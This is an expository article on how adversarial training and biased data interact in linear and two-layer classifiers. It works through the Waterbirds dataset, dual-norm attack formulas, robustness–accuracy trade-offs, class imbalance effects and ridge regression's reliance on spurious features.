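# Linear and two-layer models trained on perturbed and biased data: exact results on robustness and their limits

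## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. At every step of training, an attack changes each input slightly, in the direction that most damages the model's current answer, and the model then learns from the changed inputs. Many training sets are also biased, meaning that some irrelevant feature of the inputs tends to agree with the right answer, so a model can score well by using it. Theorists have studied how adversarial training and bias interact, mostly in models small enough to solve. The question is whether perturbing the inputs in a biased training set makes the model rely more or less on the irrelevant feature. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training tends to increase the reliance. Wang, Pan and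 Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the effect can go either way.

### Birds and backgrounds

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Bird type and background together define four groups of very unequal size. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, count 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

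The bird is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label, or at least stays tied to it, in every distribution considered. The background is a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in most training examples but need not do so at test time. Moayeri and colleagues formalise this by requiring that the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. The data bias, written ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) centres its analysis on this measure. A value of 0.5 would mean no bias. In Waterbirds, ζ is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 0.95.

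A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of new pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set. But it would get every picture right in two of the groups and every picture wrong in the other two, so its balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of its accuracies on the four groups, would be 50%. Such a model lacks distribution robustness, which means keeping accuracy when the mix of groups or features differs between training and test data. The name for the average over groups varies between papers. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of such shifts, calls it "adjusted accuracy" and uses "balanced accuracy" for an average over classes.

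Real networks do better than that, but their accuracy on the worst group is still well below their average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and got 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer got 93.6% and 74.9% with the same architecture. The two averages are not comparable, because 97.3% weights each group by its share of the training set, while 93.6% is plain test accuracy. The training recipes also differ. Large general-purpose models show a gap too. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that Roder and Schweighofer instructed to ignore the background, reached 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group, although some of that gap may exist because one group's pictures are harder.

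Adversarial robustness is a different property, which a model has if it keeps its accuracy when an attacker makes a small change to each input, chosen to make the model err. The attacker's budget ε limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. An ℓ2 budget caps the change's Euclidean length, while an ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single coordinate, such as one pixel. A model that uses only the background may resist small attacks very well if the background is a strong signal, and still fail when the birds appear against the wrong background.

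### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" can mean the skew ζ, which is a property of the data, or a preference of the training algorithm. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) describe an inductive bias of gradient descent toward simpler solutions in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Theorists use "implicit bias" for an algorithm's tendency to pick one solution among many that fit the data. An algorithm can have such a preference even when the data have no skew.

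Programmers also use "bias" for a model's constant term, a number added to its score regardless of the input. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, report that the image-text model SigLIP has a learned bias of −12.9 and that CLIP, a model of similar design, has none. This difference does not show which model relies more on backgrounds.

### The two models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers with the sign of the total:

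f(x) = w·x + b

The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The product y f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the model's answer is right. Theorists often reduce the image to two numbers, x₁ for the bird and x₂ for the background, so that the weights show how much the model relies on each. If the two features have the same scale, a model with weights (3, 4) relies more on the background than on the bird.

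In the data model of Wang and Wang, each of these numbers is noisy. The bird feature follows a Gaussian distribution centered at +μ₁ for waterbirds and −μ₁ for landbirds. The background feature scatters around +μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of this mean matches the label in a fraction ζ of cases. How easily a classifier can use a feature depends on its separability m, the squared distance of the class mean from zero, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A feature with class means at ±2 and a standard deviation of 1 has m = 4, and doubling the standard deviation reduces m to 1. (For a feature with several dimensions, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise.) Because this kind of model is symmetric, the four groups reduce to two, one where label and background agree and one where they disagree. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*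 (2022) defines groups the same way in a similar Gaussian model.

A two-layer network has one hidden layer of k nonlinear units and a linear output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

The function σ is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ, the sum would be a single linear classifier. Two simplifications make linear methods applicable to the network. In a random-features model, the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights a₁ to aₖ. In the lazy regime, training adjusts both layers, but the network is so wide that its weights barely change, and it behaves like a linear model in fixed features.

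### What an attack costs a linear model

Add a perturbation δ to the input of a linear classifier. The margin changes from y(w·x + b) to

y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on δ, so the attacker has to make y(w·δ) as negative as the budget allows. The input and the constant b play no part in that choice. Now, the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1 is by definition the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. A perturbation of size ε can do ε times as much, and reversing its direction reverses the sign of the effect. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is therefore

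y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗

This identity is exact. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the ℓ∞ case, and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) gives the identity for every ℓr norm with r ≥ 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

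Suppose a linear model has weights (3, 4) and the input is a waterbird. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack points directly opposite the weights, δ = −ε(0.6, 0.8), and lowers the margin by ε(1.8 + 3.2) = 5ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full ε, δ = −ε(1, 1), which lowers the margin by 7ε. Most of the difference arises because the ℓ∞ perturbation is longer, with a Euclidean length of 1.41ε. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.41ε would lower the margin slightly more, by 7.07ε. Wang and colleagues allow for this by giving the ℓ2 attacker √d times the ℓ∞ budget, where d is the number of input dimensions.

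The identity also gives the size of the smallest attack that can flip an answer, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) derives this as the shortest distance to the decision boundary. With the same weights, flipping the answer for a picture with a margin of 10 takes an ℓ2 attack of size at least 2 or an ℓ∞ attack of size at least about 1.43.

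With this identity, a model can be trained against the attack without searching for the worst perturbation. Any loss that falls as the margin grows is highest where the margin is lowest, so one can put the lowered margin into the loss and minimise as usual. The dual norm then acts as a penalty on the weights, and the penalty depends on the attack. Changing the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 1), so that the model uses the background a little, raises the ℓ2 norm from 3 to 3.16 but the ℓ1 norm from 3 to 4.

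Two-layer networks have no such identity, because the damage an attack does depends on the input. For example, two ReLU units can compute f(x) = |x|, and an attack of size 1 can lower that output by 1 at x = 2 but only by 0.5 at x = 0.5. The most damaging attack therefore has to be found separately for each input.

### Four ways to perturb training data

Adversarial training in the strict sense perturbs the inputs against the current model at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two nested parts: choose the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of

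max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the loss. For deep networks they approximate the inner maximum by repeated small gradient steps. For a linear classifier the dual norm supplies it exactly.

A one-shot perturbation is simpler. Wang and colleagues train a first classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the whole training set once, and train a second classifier on the result. If the first classifier has weights (3, 4) and the perturbation has an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every waterbird moves by (−ε, −ε) and every landbird by (+ε, +ε). The Gaussian clusters move toward each other but keep their shape, so the problem stays solvable. But the perturbation targets the first classifier and isn't updated as the second classifier's weights change, so the dual norm of the second classifier's weights never enters its loss. Wang and colleagues propose the procedure as a substitute for adversarial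 training and report matching patterns in simulations, but they leave the theory of the step-by-step version open.

Someone can also attach wrong labels on purpose. They alter a picture of a landbird until a fixed model classifies it as "waterbird", then label it "waterbird", though a person would still see a landbird. The change points toward the stored label, not away from it as in an ordinary one-shot perturbation, so it becomes a feature that predicts the label. If a model trained only on such pictures does well on ordinary ones, it must have learned from the perturbations.

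Random noise is much weaker than any of these. If noise shifts each coordinate by +ε or −ε at random, the score of a classifier with weights (3, 4) changes by +7ε, +ε, −ε or −7ε with equal probability. The average change is zero, and the worst case has probability 1/4. With d coordinates and no zero weights, the worst case has probability 1/2ᵈ. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than an adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √d. In their example with 2,500 pixels, the factor was at least 15.

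Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step gradient attack on a neural network for handwritten digits and measured an error rate of 89.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9% in a larger version of the network. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% and 90.4%. The 17.9% applies only to that attack, and a stronger one might raise it.

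### What "closed form" can mean

Papers in this field often advertise closed-form or exact results, and the phrase covers results of quite different strength.

The best case is an explicit formula, such as Wang and Wang's for the accuracy of any given linear classifier on their Gaussian data. With unit noise and class means at ±1 for both features, the weights (3, 4) give an accuracy of Φ(7/5), or 92%, where bird and background agree, and Φ(−1/5), or 42%, where they conflict. (Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.) Balanced accuracy is thus 67%. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) also gives an explicit formula, for the error under ℓ∞ attack.

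Finding the best weights is harder than scoring given ones, and it often ends in a scalar equation that a computer must solve. The one-shot analysis of Wang and colleagues comes down to

c = tanh(½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c))

where c sets the relative weighting of the two features and φ is an explicit function of c, the separabilities and the attack. The unknown stands on both sides. Solving for it is quick, but a general claim about how c behaves needs either further proof or a grid of numerical solutions, and the grid covers only the values someone tried. Equations of this kind can also have several solutions. On clean data, Wang and Wang find that several classifiers may be equally good when ζ is close to 1 and the spurious feature is separable enough. For a core feature with m = 3 the threshold is a spurious feature with m = 15.

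With finite samples in many dimensions, the answer is usually a system of equations in several unknowns, such as the length of the learned weight vector and its overlap with the best one. The system is exact only in the proportional limit, where sample size and input dimension (and width, if the model has one) grow together at fixed ratios. At finite sizes it is an approximation, often a good one, but its error should be checked by simulation.

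A bound with unspecified constants is the least informative kind of result. Wang and Wang show that a small change in ζ changes test accuracy by at most a quantity proportional to M/(ζ(1 − ζ)), where M is an unspecified positive constant. It is useful to know that the bound loosens sharply as ζ approaches 1, but nobody can compute an accuracy from it. Fawzi and colleagues, by contrast, write out every constant in their bounds, and the factor of 15 for 2,500 pixels follows directly. Some results described as "closed form" are also bounds rather than exact values. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the term for a lower bound, which limits the quantity of interest from one side only.

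## Exact accuracy under attack for a linear classifier

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some distributions, any highly accurate classifier is easy to fool. A classifier can also be fragile because it was trained on too few examples or with a poor algorithm, but the fragility they describe comes from the data and would persist with unlimited samples. We can therefore examine their claim by assuming that the learner knows the distribution exactly and calculating the classifier's accuracy under attack.

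### The formula and its assumptions

The usual setting has two classes with means μ and −μ. An input is

x = yμ + z

where y = ±1 is the label and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. This model has no data bias yet, since the mean of every feature always follows the label.

Take a linear classifier with no constant term. Its margin on a random input is w·μ + y(w·z). A weighted sum of Gaussian noise is Gaussian, and flipping its sign changes nothing, so the margin is a single Gaussian number with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The best attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗, which shifts the mean and leaves the spread alone. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst attack within the budget. It equals the probability that the lowered margin is positive:

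robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw))

Setting ε = 0 gives the accuracy on clean inputs. For weights (3, 4), means of 1 and unit noise, this is Φ(7/5), or 92%. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5 reduces it to Φ(4.5/5), or 82%, and an ℓ∞ attack with the same ε reduces it to Φ(3.5/5), or 76%.

With Gaussian noise, the mean and standard deviation of the score determine the accuracy, however many features there are. This isn't true of noise in general. Because the classifier is linear, the attacker's problem can be solved using the dual norm. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) does this for any covariance Σ. The classifier needs no threshold if the classes are equally common and it beats chance under attack. By symmetry, the margin has the same distribution in both classes, so adding a nonzero constant to the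 score would lower accuracy on one class more than it raised accuracy on the other.

Adversarial training minimises a loss, whereas the formula describes errors. Even so, if two weight vectors have the same length and Σ = I, the one with the larger w·μ − ε‖w‖∗ has the lower expected loss for any strictly decreasing loss. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, by Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, uses this to show that adversarial training without a constant term finds the direction with the best robust accuracy. With a constant term, the result still holds when the classes are equally common, but it can fail when they are not.

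### The best robust classifier

When Σ = I, the best robust classifier maximises

(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / ‖w‖₂

Under an ℓ2 attack the dual norm is also ‖w‖₂, so the expression becomes w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε. The attack subtracts the same ε whatever the weights are. The best weights therefore point along μ, as they do without an attack, so making the classifier robust does not reduce its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

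Under an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the numerator splits into one term per feature. A weight with the same sign as its mean contributes |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). If |μⱼ| is below ε, any nonzero weight on that feature reduces the numerator, so the best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the problem is the same as without an attack, except that every mean is moved toward zero by ε, and the best weights are proportional to these shrunken means. Statisticians call this combination of zeroing and shrinking soft-thresholding.

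Suppose the bird feature has mean 2 and the background feature has mean 1. The best clean weights then have the ratio 2:1. An attack with ε = 0.5 shrinks the means to 1.5 and 0.5, so the best ratio becomes 3:1. With ε = 1, the best weight on the background is zero. Compared with the best clean weights, using only the bird feature lowers clean accuracy from 98.7% to 97.7% and raises accuracy under the ε = 1 attack from 81.4% to 84.1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best weights thus shift toward whichever feature has the larger mean, which need not be the bird.

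Dobriban and colleagues proved both results for classes of any relative size, crediting the balanced ℓ∞ case to earlier work. Their ℓ2 theorem is much stronger than the derivation above because it covers all classifiers, including deep networks. For a waterbird, an attacker with budget ε in effect enlarges the region where the classifier answers "landbird" by ε on all sides. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged this way. One can therefore replace each of the two answer regions with a half-space without raising the error on either class. These half-spaces overlap or meet, so a single flat boundary can separate the two answers. The ℓ∞ theorem compares only linear classifiers, but earlier work they cite used optimal transport to show that nonlinear classifiers do no better when the classes are equally common.

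The ℓ2 result depends on equal noise in all directions. For a general Σ and equally common classes, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best weights against an ℓ2 budget of ε as

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε. The best clean weights are Σ⁻¹μ, so the attack has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of variance τ in every direction. Take two features with means of 1 and noise variances of 1 and 0.25. The clean weights have the ratio 1:4, since the second feature is less noisy. At ε = 0.94, which corresponds to τ = 1, the ratio is 1:1.6. Clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to 97.9%, and robust accuracy rises from 69% to 74%. A clean classifier values a feature for its mean relative to its noise, but an attacker has to overcome the mean itself, and low noise offers little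 protection.

### Many weak features

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean 0.02 and unit noise. A single feature gives an accuracy of 50.8%. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.02 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, so the sign of the average is correct with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 against the label, which is 4% of the standard deviation of each feature's noise, the mean of the average becomes −0.02 and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), or 2.3%.

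Because every mean is below ε, any linear classifier without a constant term does worse than 50% under this attack, whatever its weights, and ignoring the input would do better. With more features, an even smaller shift is enough. A million features with mean 0.002 give the same 97.7% accuracy, and a shift of 0.004 in each feature reduces it to 2.3%. These shifts are small in each coordinate but not in Euclidean length. In the first example the length is 4, which is the whole distance between the two class means. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.04 would leave accuracy at 97.5%.

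In the model of Tsipras and colleagues there are d such weak features, with mean η times the label and unit noise, plus one strong feature x₁. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attack with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and with 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

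The proof uses only the fact that a shift of 2η gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so it needs no Gaussian formula. Let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ matches the label, and β its error rate where x₁ doesn't. The clean error is pα + (1 − p)β. After the attack, an input whose x₁ matches the label has the same distribution as a clean input of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would misclassify that clean input, which happens at rate β. Robust accuracy under this attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. For p ≥ 0.5, each term is at most p/(1 − p) times the corresponding term of the clean error, so robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. This bound holds for any sample size, architecture and training method.

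A second theorem in the same paper describes the result of training a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises a particular margin loss, in this model. It assumes weights of unit length, η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975. Ordinary training on unlimited data produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces one that gives zero weight to all the weak features and has accuracy p both on clean inputs and under any attack with 2η ≤ ε < 1.

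The model also bears on spurious features. The strong feature, x₁, agrees with the label in 95% of examples, as the background does in Waterbirds. If that agreement fell to 50% at test time, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy would also fall to 50%, while the ordinary classifier's would stay above 99%. Tsipras and colleagues don't consider such a shift and treat x₁ only as the robust feature.

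The shrinkage pattern was also checked on real data, using linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold that depended on ε. A classifier trained normally on only a few of the most correlated pixels was more robust than one trained adversarially on all pixels. That fits the model, though handwritten digits are an unusually easy case for linear classifiers.

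### Unequal classes

If one class is more common, the constant term returns. Let π be the share of waterbirds and q = log((1 − π)/π). For Σ = I and an ℓ2 budget ε < ‖μ‖₂, the optimum of Dobriban and colleagues answers "waterbird" when

x·μ > q / (2(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂))

The robust classifier has the same direction as without an attack, but its threshold moves further into the rarer class's side. In one of the paper's examples, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, so the threshold doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. By the Gaussian formula, clean accuracy falls from 62% to 35% on the rarer class and rises from 95.5% to 99.1% on the common class. Overall, the robust classifier loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 2.2 points of robust accuracy, but the rarer class's accuracy under attack falls from 42% to 19%.

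Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, separate this effect from the loss that balanced classes also suffer. Let the common class be R times as frequent as the rare one. For Σ = I and an ℓ∞ attack that leaves at least one mean above zero, write v for the vector of shrunken means. Their formulas for the robust classifier's errors on clean inputs then reduce to

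rare class: Φ(−μ·v/‖v‖₂ + log R / (2‖v‖₂))

common class: Φ(−μ·v/‖v‖₂ − log R / (2‖v‖₂))

Replacing v with μ gives the errors of the best clean classifier. Shrinkage can turn v away from μ, which makes the first term less negative and raises the error on both classes. Shrinkage also shortens v, which enlarges the second term, raising the error on the rare class and lowering it on the common one. Hu and colleagues prove that the accuracy gap between the classes grows in this way for any Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and any ℓp attack, as long as R > 1.

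The growth can be large. In the paper's example, four features have mean 1 and 48 have mean 0.5, with a budget of ε = 0.75 and R = e², or about 7.4. The best clean classifier errs on less than 0.1% of either class. The attack eliminates the 48 weaker features, which alone would raise the error to 2.3% in both classes. It also shrinks the other four means to 0.25, and the resulting threshold misclassifies half of the rare class, even on clean inputs. The common class keeps an error below 0.1%. The rare class is only 12% of the data, so overall clean accuracy is still 94% and mostly hides that class's high error rate.

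Classes can also be unequal in difficulty. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, who wanted to explain large accuracy gaps between classes in adversarially trained deep networks, gave two equally common classes different amounts of noise. All d features have mean ±η. The noise has standard deviation σ in the easier class and Kσ in the harder one, with K > 1. The best linear classifier then has these clean errors:

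easier class: Φ(A − K√(A² + q))

harder class: Φ(−KA + √(A² + q))

Here A = 2√d η/((K² − 1)σ), and q now stands for 2 log K/(K² − 1). An ℓ∞ attack moves both means toward zero by ε, so the robust threshold is the clean threshold for means of ±(η − ε). The robust classifier's errors on clean inputs follow from replacing η with η − ε in A, then subtracting √d ε/σ inside the first Φ and √d ε/(Kσ) inside the second.

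With a single feature, η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1, the threshold moves from −0.34 to 0.24, toward the harder class. The harder class's error on clean inputs rises from 12% to 19%, and the easier class's error falls from 4.8% to 1.3%. Xu and colleagues prove that the errors always change in these directions when 0 < ε < η. Their theorems compare only linear classifiers. This restriction matters because the best classifier on clean inputs has a curved boundary when the noise is unequal.

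For three classes arranged along a line, Dobriban and colleagues found that the region assigned to the middle class is useful only if it is wider than 2ε, because an attacker can push every point out of a narrower one. When the middle class is rare enough, the best robust classifier of this type never predicts it, and a slight change in class frequencies can make a region wider than 2ε appear all at once.

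### Distributions without a trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for one family of distributions, but the Gaussian model includes cases without one. With equally common classes and Σ = I, the same classifier is best on clean inputs and under any ℓ2 attack with ε < ‖μ‖₂. The same is true under ℓ∞ attacks if all the feature means have the same size and ε is smaller than that size, because shrinking them equally doesn't change the direction of μ. In the example with 10,000 features, averaging remains the best linear strategy up to ε = 0.02.

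When the classes are unequal, whether robustness widens or narrows the gap between them also depends on the tails of the noise, which are hard to establish for real images. Hu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often. If the common class is frequent enough, the best clean classifier and the best ℓ∞-robust one both assign every input to it, so robustness does not change the gap. If the means are far enough apart and both thresholds are finite, robustness narrows the gap.

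Whether image data resemble the model of Tsipras and colleagues is disputed. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes are so rarely very close together that test sets contain no such pairs. Gaussian classes, by contrast, always overlap. This suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such test sets, but training may still fail to find it. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that models might rely on fragile features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists.

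*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, about what counts as an attack. In a version of the model with one weak feature, suppose the attacker takes an input with label +1, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = η, and changes x₂ to −η. Both features now point to −1, which has become the more probable label. By that paper's definition, the changed input is not a proper adversarial example. The objection seems right for the toy model, where nothing besides the features could show an observer that the label is still +1. A person looking at a slightly altered photograph of a waterbird does have other information about the label, so it's less clear that the objection applies to images.

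The structure of the data can also reduce the conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that when a few hidden variables generate the data, a classifier can be nearly optimal on both kinds of input at once. Zhang and colleagues study a broad class of smooth distributions without assuming Gaussian noise. They prove that for the least favourable distribution in this class, an attack raises the error above the lowest possible clean error, even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The increase may be much smaller for a particular data set.

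## How a linear model comes to rely on a spurious feature

A linear model trained on unperturbed but biased data often gives weight to the spurious feature. Sometimes this raises accuracy on the training distribution, because the core feature is noisy and the spurious one carries extra information about the label. But the model can also give weight to the spurious feature when it adds no information beyond the core feature. A penalty on large weights, a small training set, or stopping training early can cause this.

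### A noisy core feature

If the bird in a picture is hard to make out, the background is a reasonable hint. Wang and Wang work out how much weight the hint should get. Their model is the Gaussian one described earlier, with data bias ζ and separabilities m₁ for the bird and m₂ for the background. The classes are equally common, the noise in the two features is independent, and the data are unlimited. Up to an overall scale, the linear classifier with the highest training accuracy then has the weights

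bird: Σ₁⁻¹μ₁

background: τ Σ₂⁻¹μ₂

With τ = 0 the classifier ignores the background. With τ = 1 it weights the background as if it always matched the label.

For any τ, the margin has mean m₁ + τm₂ on pictures with a matching background and m₁ − τm₂ on pictures with a conflicting one. Its variance is m₁ + τ²m₂ in both groups. The accuracies are therefore

matching: Φ(s₊), with s₊ = (m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)

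conflicting: Φ(s₋), with s₋ = (m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)

Training accuracy is ζΦ(s₊) + (1 − ζ)Φ(s₋). Setting its derivative with respect to τ to zero and cancelling common factors gives

ζ(1 − τ) exp(−s₊²/2) = (1 − ζ)(1 + τ) exp(−s₋²/2)

The left side is what a slightly larger τ gains on matching pictures, and the right side is what it loses on conflicting ones. Now take logarithms, use s₊² − s₋² = 4τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂), and divide by two. The terms in 1 + τ and 1 − τ combine into the inverse hyperbolic tangent of τ, so

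τ = tanh(½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂))

Without data bias, the logarithm is zero and so is τ.

Take m₁ = m₂ = 4 and ζ = 0.9. The right side becomes tanh(1.099 − 4τ/(1 + τ²)), which is 0.318 at τ = 0.2 and 0.156 at τ = 0.25. It equals τ at about 0.228. The classifier is then right on 99.2% of matching pictures and 93.4% of conflicting ones, or 98.6% of the training distribution. Using the bird alone would give 97.7% in both groups. Relying on the background thus gains 0.9 points of training accuracy and costs 4.3 points on the conflicting pictures. Other cases follow in the same way:

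| m₁ (bird) | m₂ | ζ | τ | Matching | Conflicting | Bird alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 99.4% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 98.1% | 28.0% | 84.1% |

In the last row, where the bird feature is weak and the background is clear, the best linear classifier gets 94.6% of the training distribution right but does worse than random guessing on conflicting pictures. The table shows that τ alone does not predict the damage well, because the size of the background's contribution also depends on m₂.

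Wang and Wang measure reliance by τm₂/m₁, the background's average contribution to the score divided by the bird's. They prove that a more separable core feature lowers this ratio if m₂ < m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4. A more separable spurious feature is guaranteed to raise the ratio only while m₂ is at most 2(√(m₁ + 1) + 1), which is 6 for m₁ = 3. Beyond that point the effect can reverse. With m₁ = 3 and ζ = 0.99, accuracy on conflicting pictures falls from 74% to 60% as m₂ increases from 2 to 6, then rises to 61% at m₂ = 10.

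If m₂ exceeds m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4, the equation for τ can have three solutions. These are the classifiers described earlier as equally good, but Wang and Wang's description of all three as optimal seems too strong, because the equation only requires the derivative of accuracy to be zero. The middle solution is a local minimum of accuracy, and the outer two are local maxima, usually of different heights. In many cases, three solutions are also rare. With m₁ = 3 and m₂ = 20, they occur only for ζ between 0.99974 and 0.99982.

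A more serious restriction is that the classifier is the best only among linear ones. A background, however clear, can change the odds of the label by at most a factor of ζ/(1 − ζ), so an ideal classifier would cap its influence, which a linear score doesn't do.

The formulas still describe some real models well. Wang and Wang varied ζ in several image data sets, estimated m₁ and m₂ from the test accuracies at ζ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.999, and used these estimates to predict the accuracy at other values of ζ. The predictions were close for linear models and three deep architectures, except for AlexNet, an older image network, on their version of Waterbirds. Since they fitted two numbers to each curve, the match supports the predicted shape of the curve more than it supports the Gaussian model behind it.

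### A penalty on the weights

Now suppose that the core feature determines the label completely. Ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, can still give weight to the spurious feature. It minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Let the label equal the core feature x₁, so that the true weights are (1, 0). Both features have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. With unlimited data, ridge regression minimises

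(1 − w₁)² + w₂² − 2ρ(1 − w₁)w₂ + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two linear equations:

(1 + λ)w₁ + ρw₂ = 1

ρw₁ + (1 + λ)w₂ = ρ

Their solution is

w₁ = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

w₂ = ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

For ρ = λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. Without the penalty, w₂ is zero.

The penalty shrinks w₁ below 1, so the core feature no longer explains the whole label. The remaining error is proportional to x₁, so it correlates with x₂. A small weight on x₂ removes some of that error and adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the penalty squares the weights. In the example, the best solution that uses only the core feature is (0.667, 0), where the error plus penalty is 0.333. Spreading the weight across both features lowers this total to 0.3125.

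Increasing the penalty λ raises w₂ until λ = √(1 − ρ²). Beyond that point, both weights shrink toward zero, but the ratio w₂/w₁ = ρλ/(1 + λ − ρ²) keeps rising toward ρ. If the model is used as a classifier, the ratio is the better measure of reliance because only the sign of the score matters.

### Ridge regression in many dimensions

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) extends this to d core features, d spurious features and a finite number n of training examples. All features are Gaussian with mean zero, and the eigenvalues of their joint covariance Σ stay between two positive constants as d grows. The label is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise.

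C measures how much the model relies on the spurious feature. It is defined through a thought experiment that replaces the object in an image, such as a boat on blue water, with an unrelated object and keeps the background. C is the covariance between the model's output on such altered images and the labels of the originals. Only the background links the two, so a model that ignores the background has C = 0. In the two-feature example, C = ρw₂ = 0.0625.

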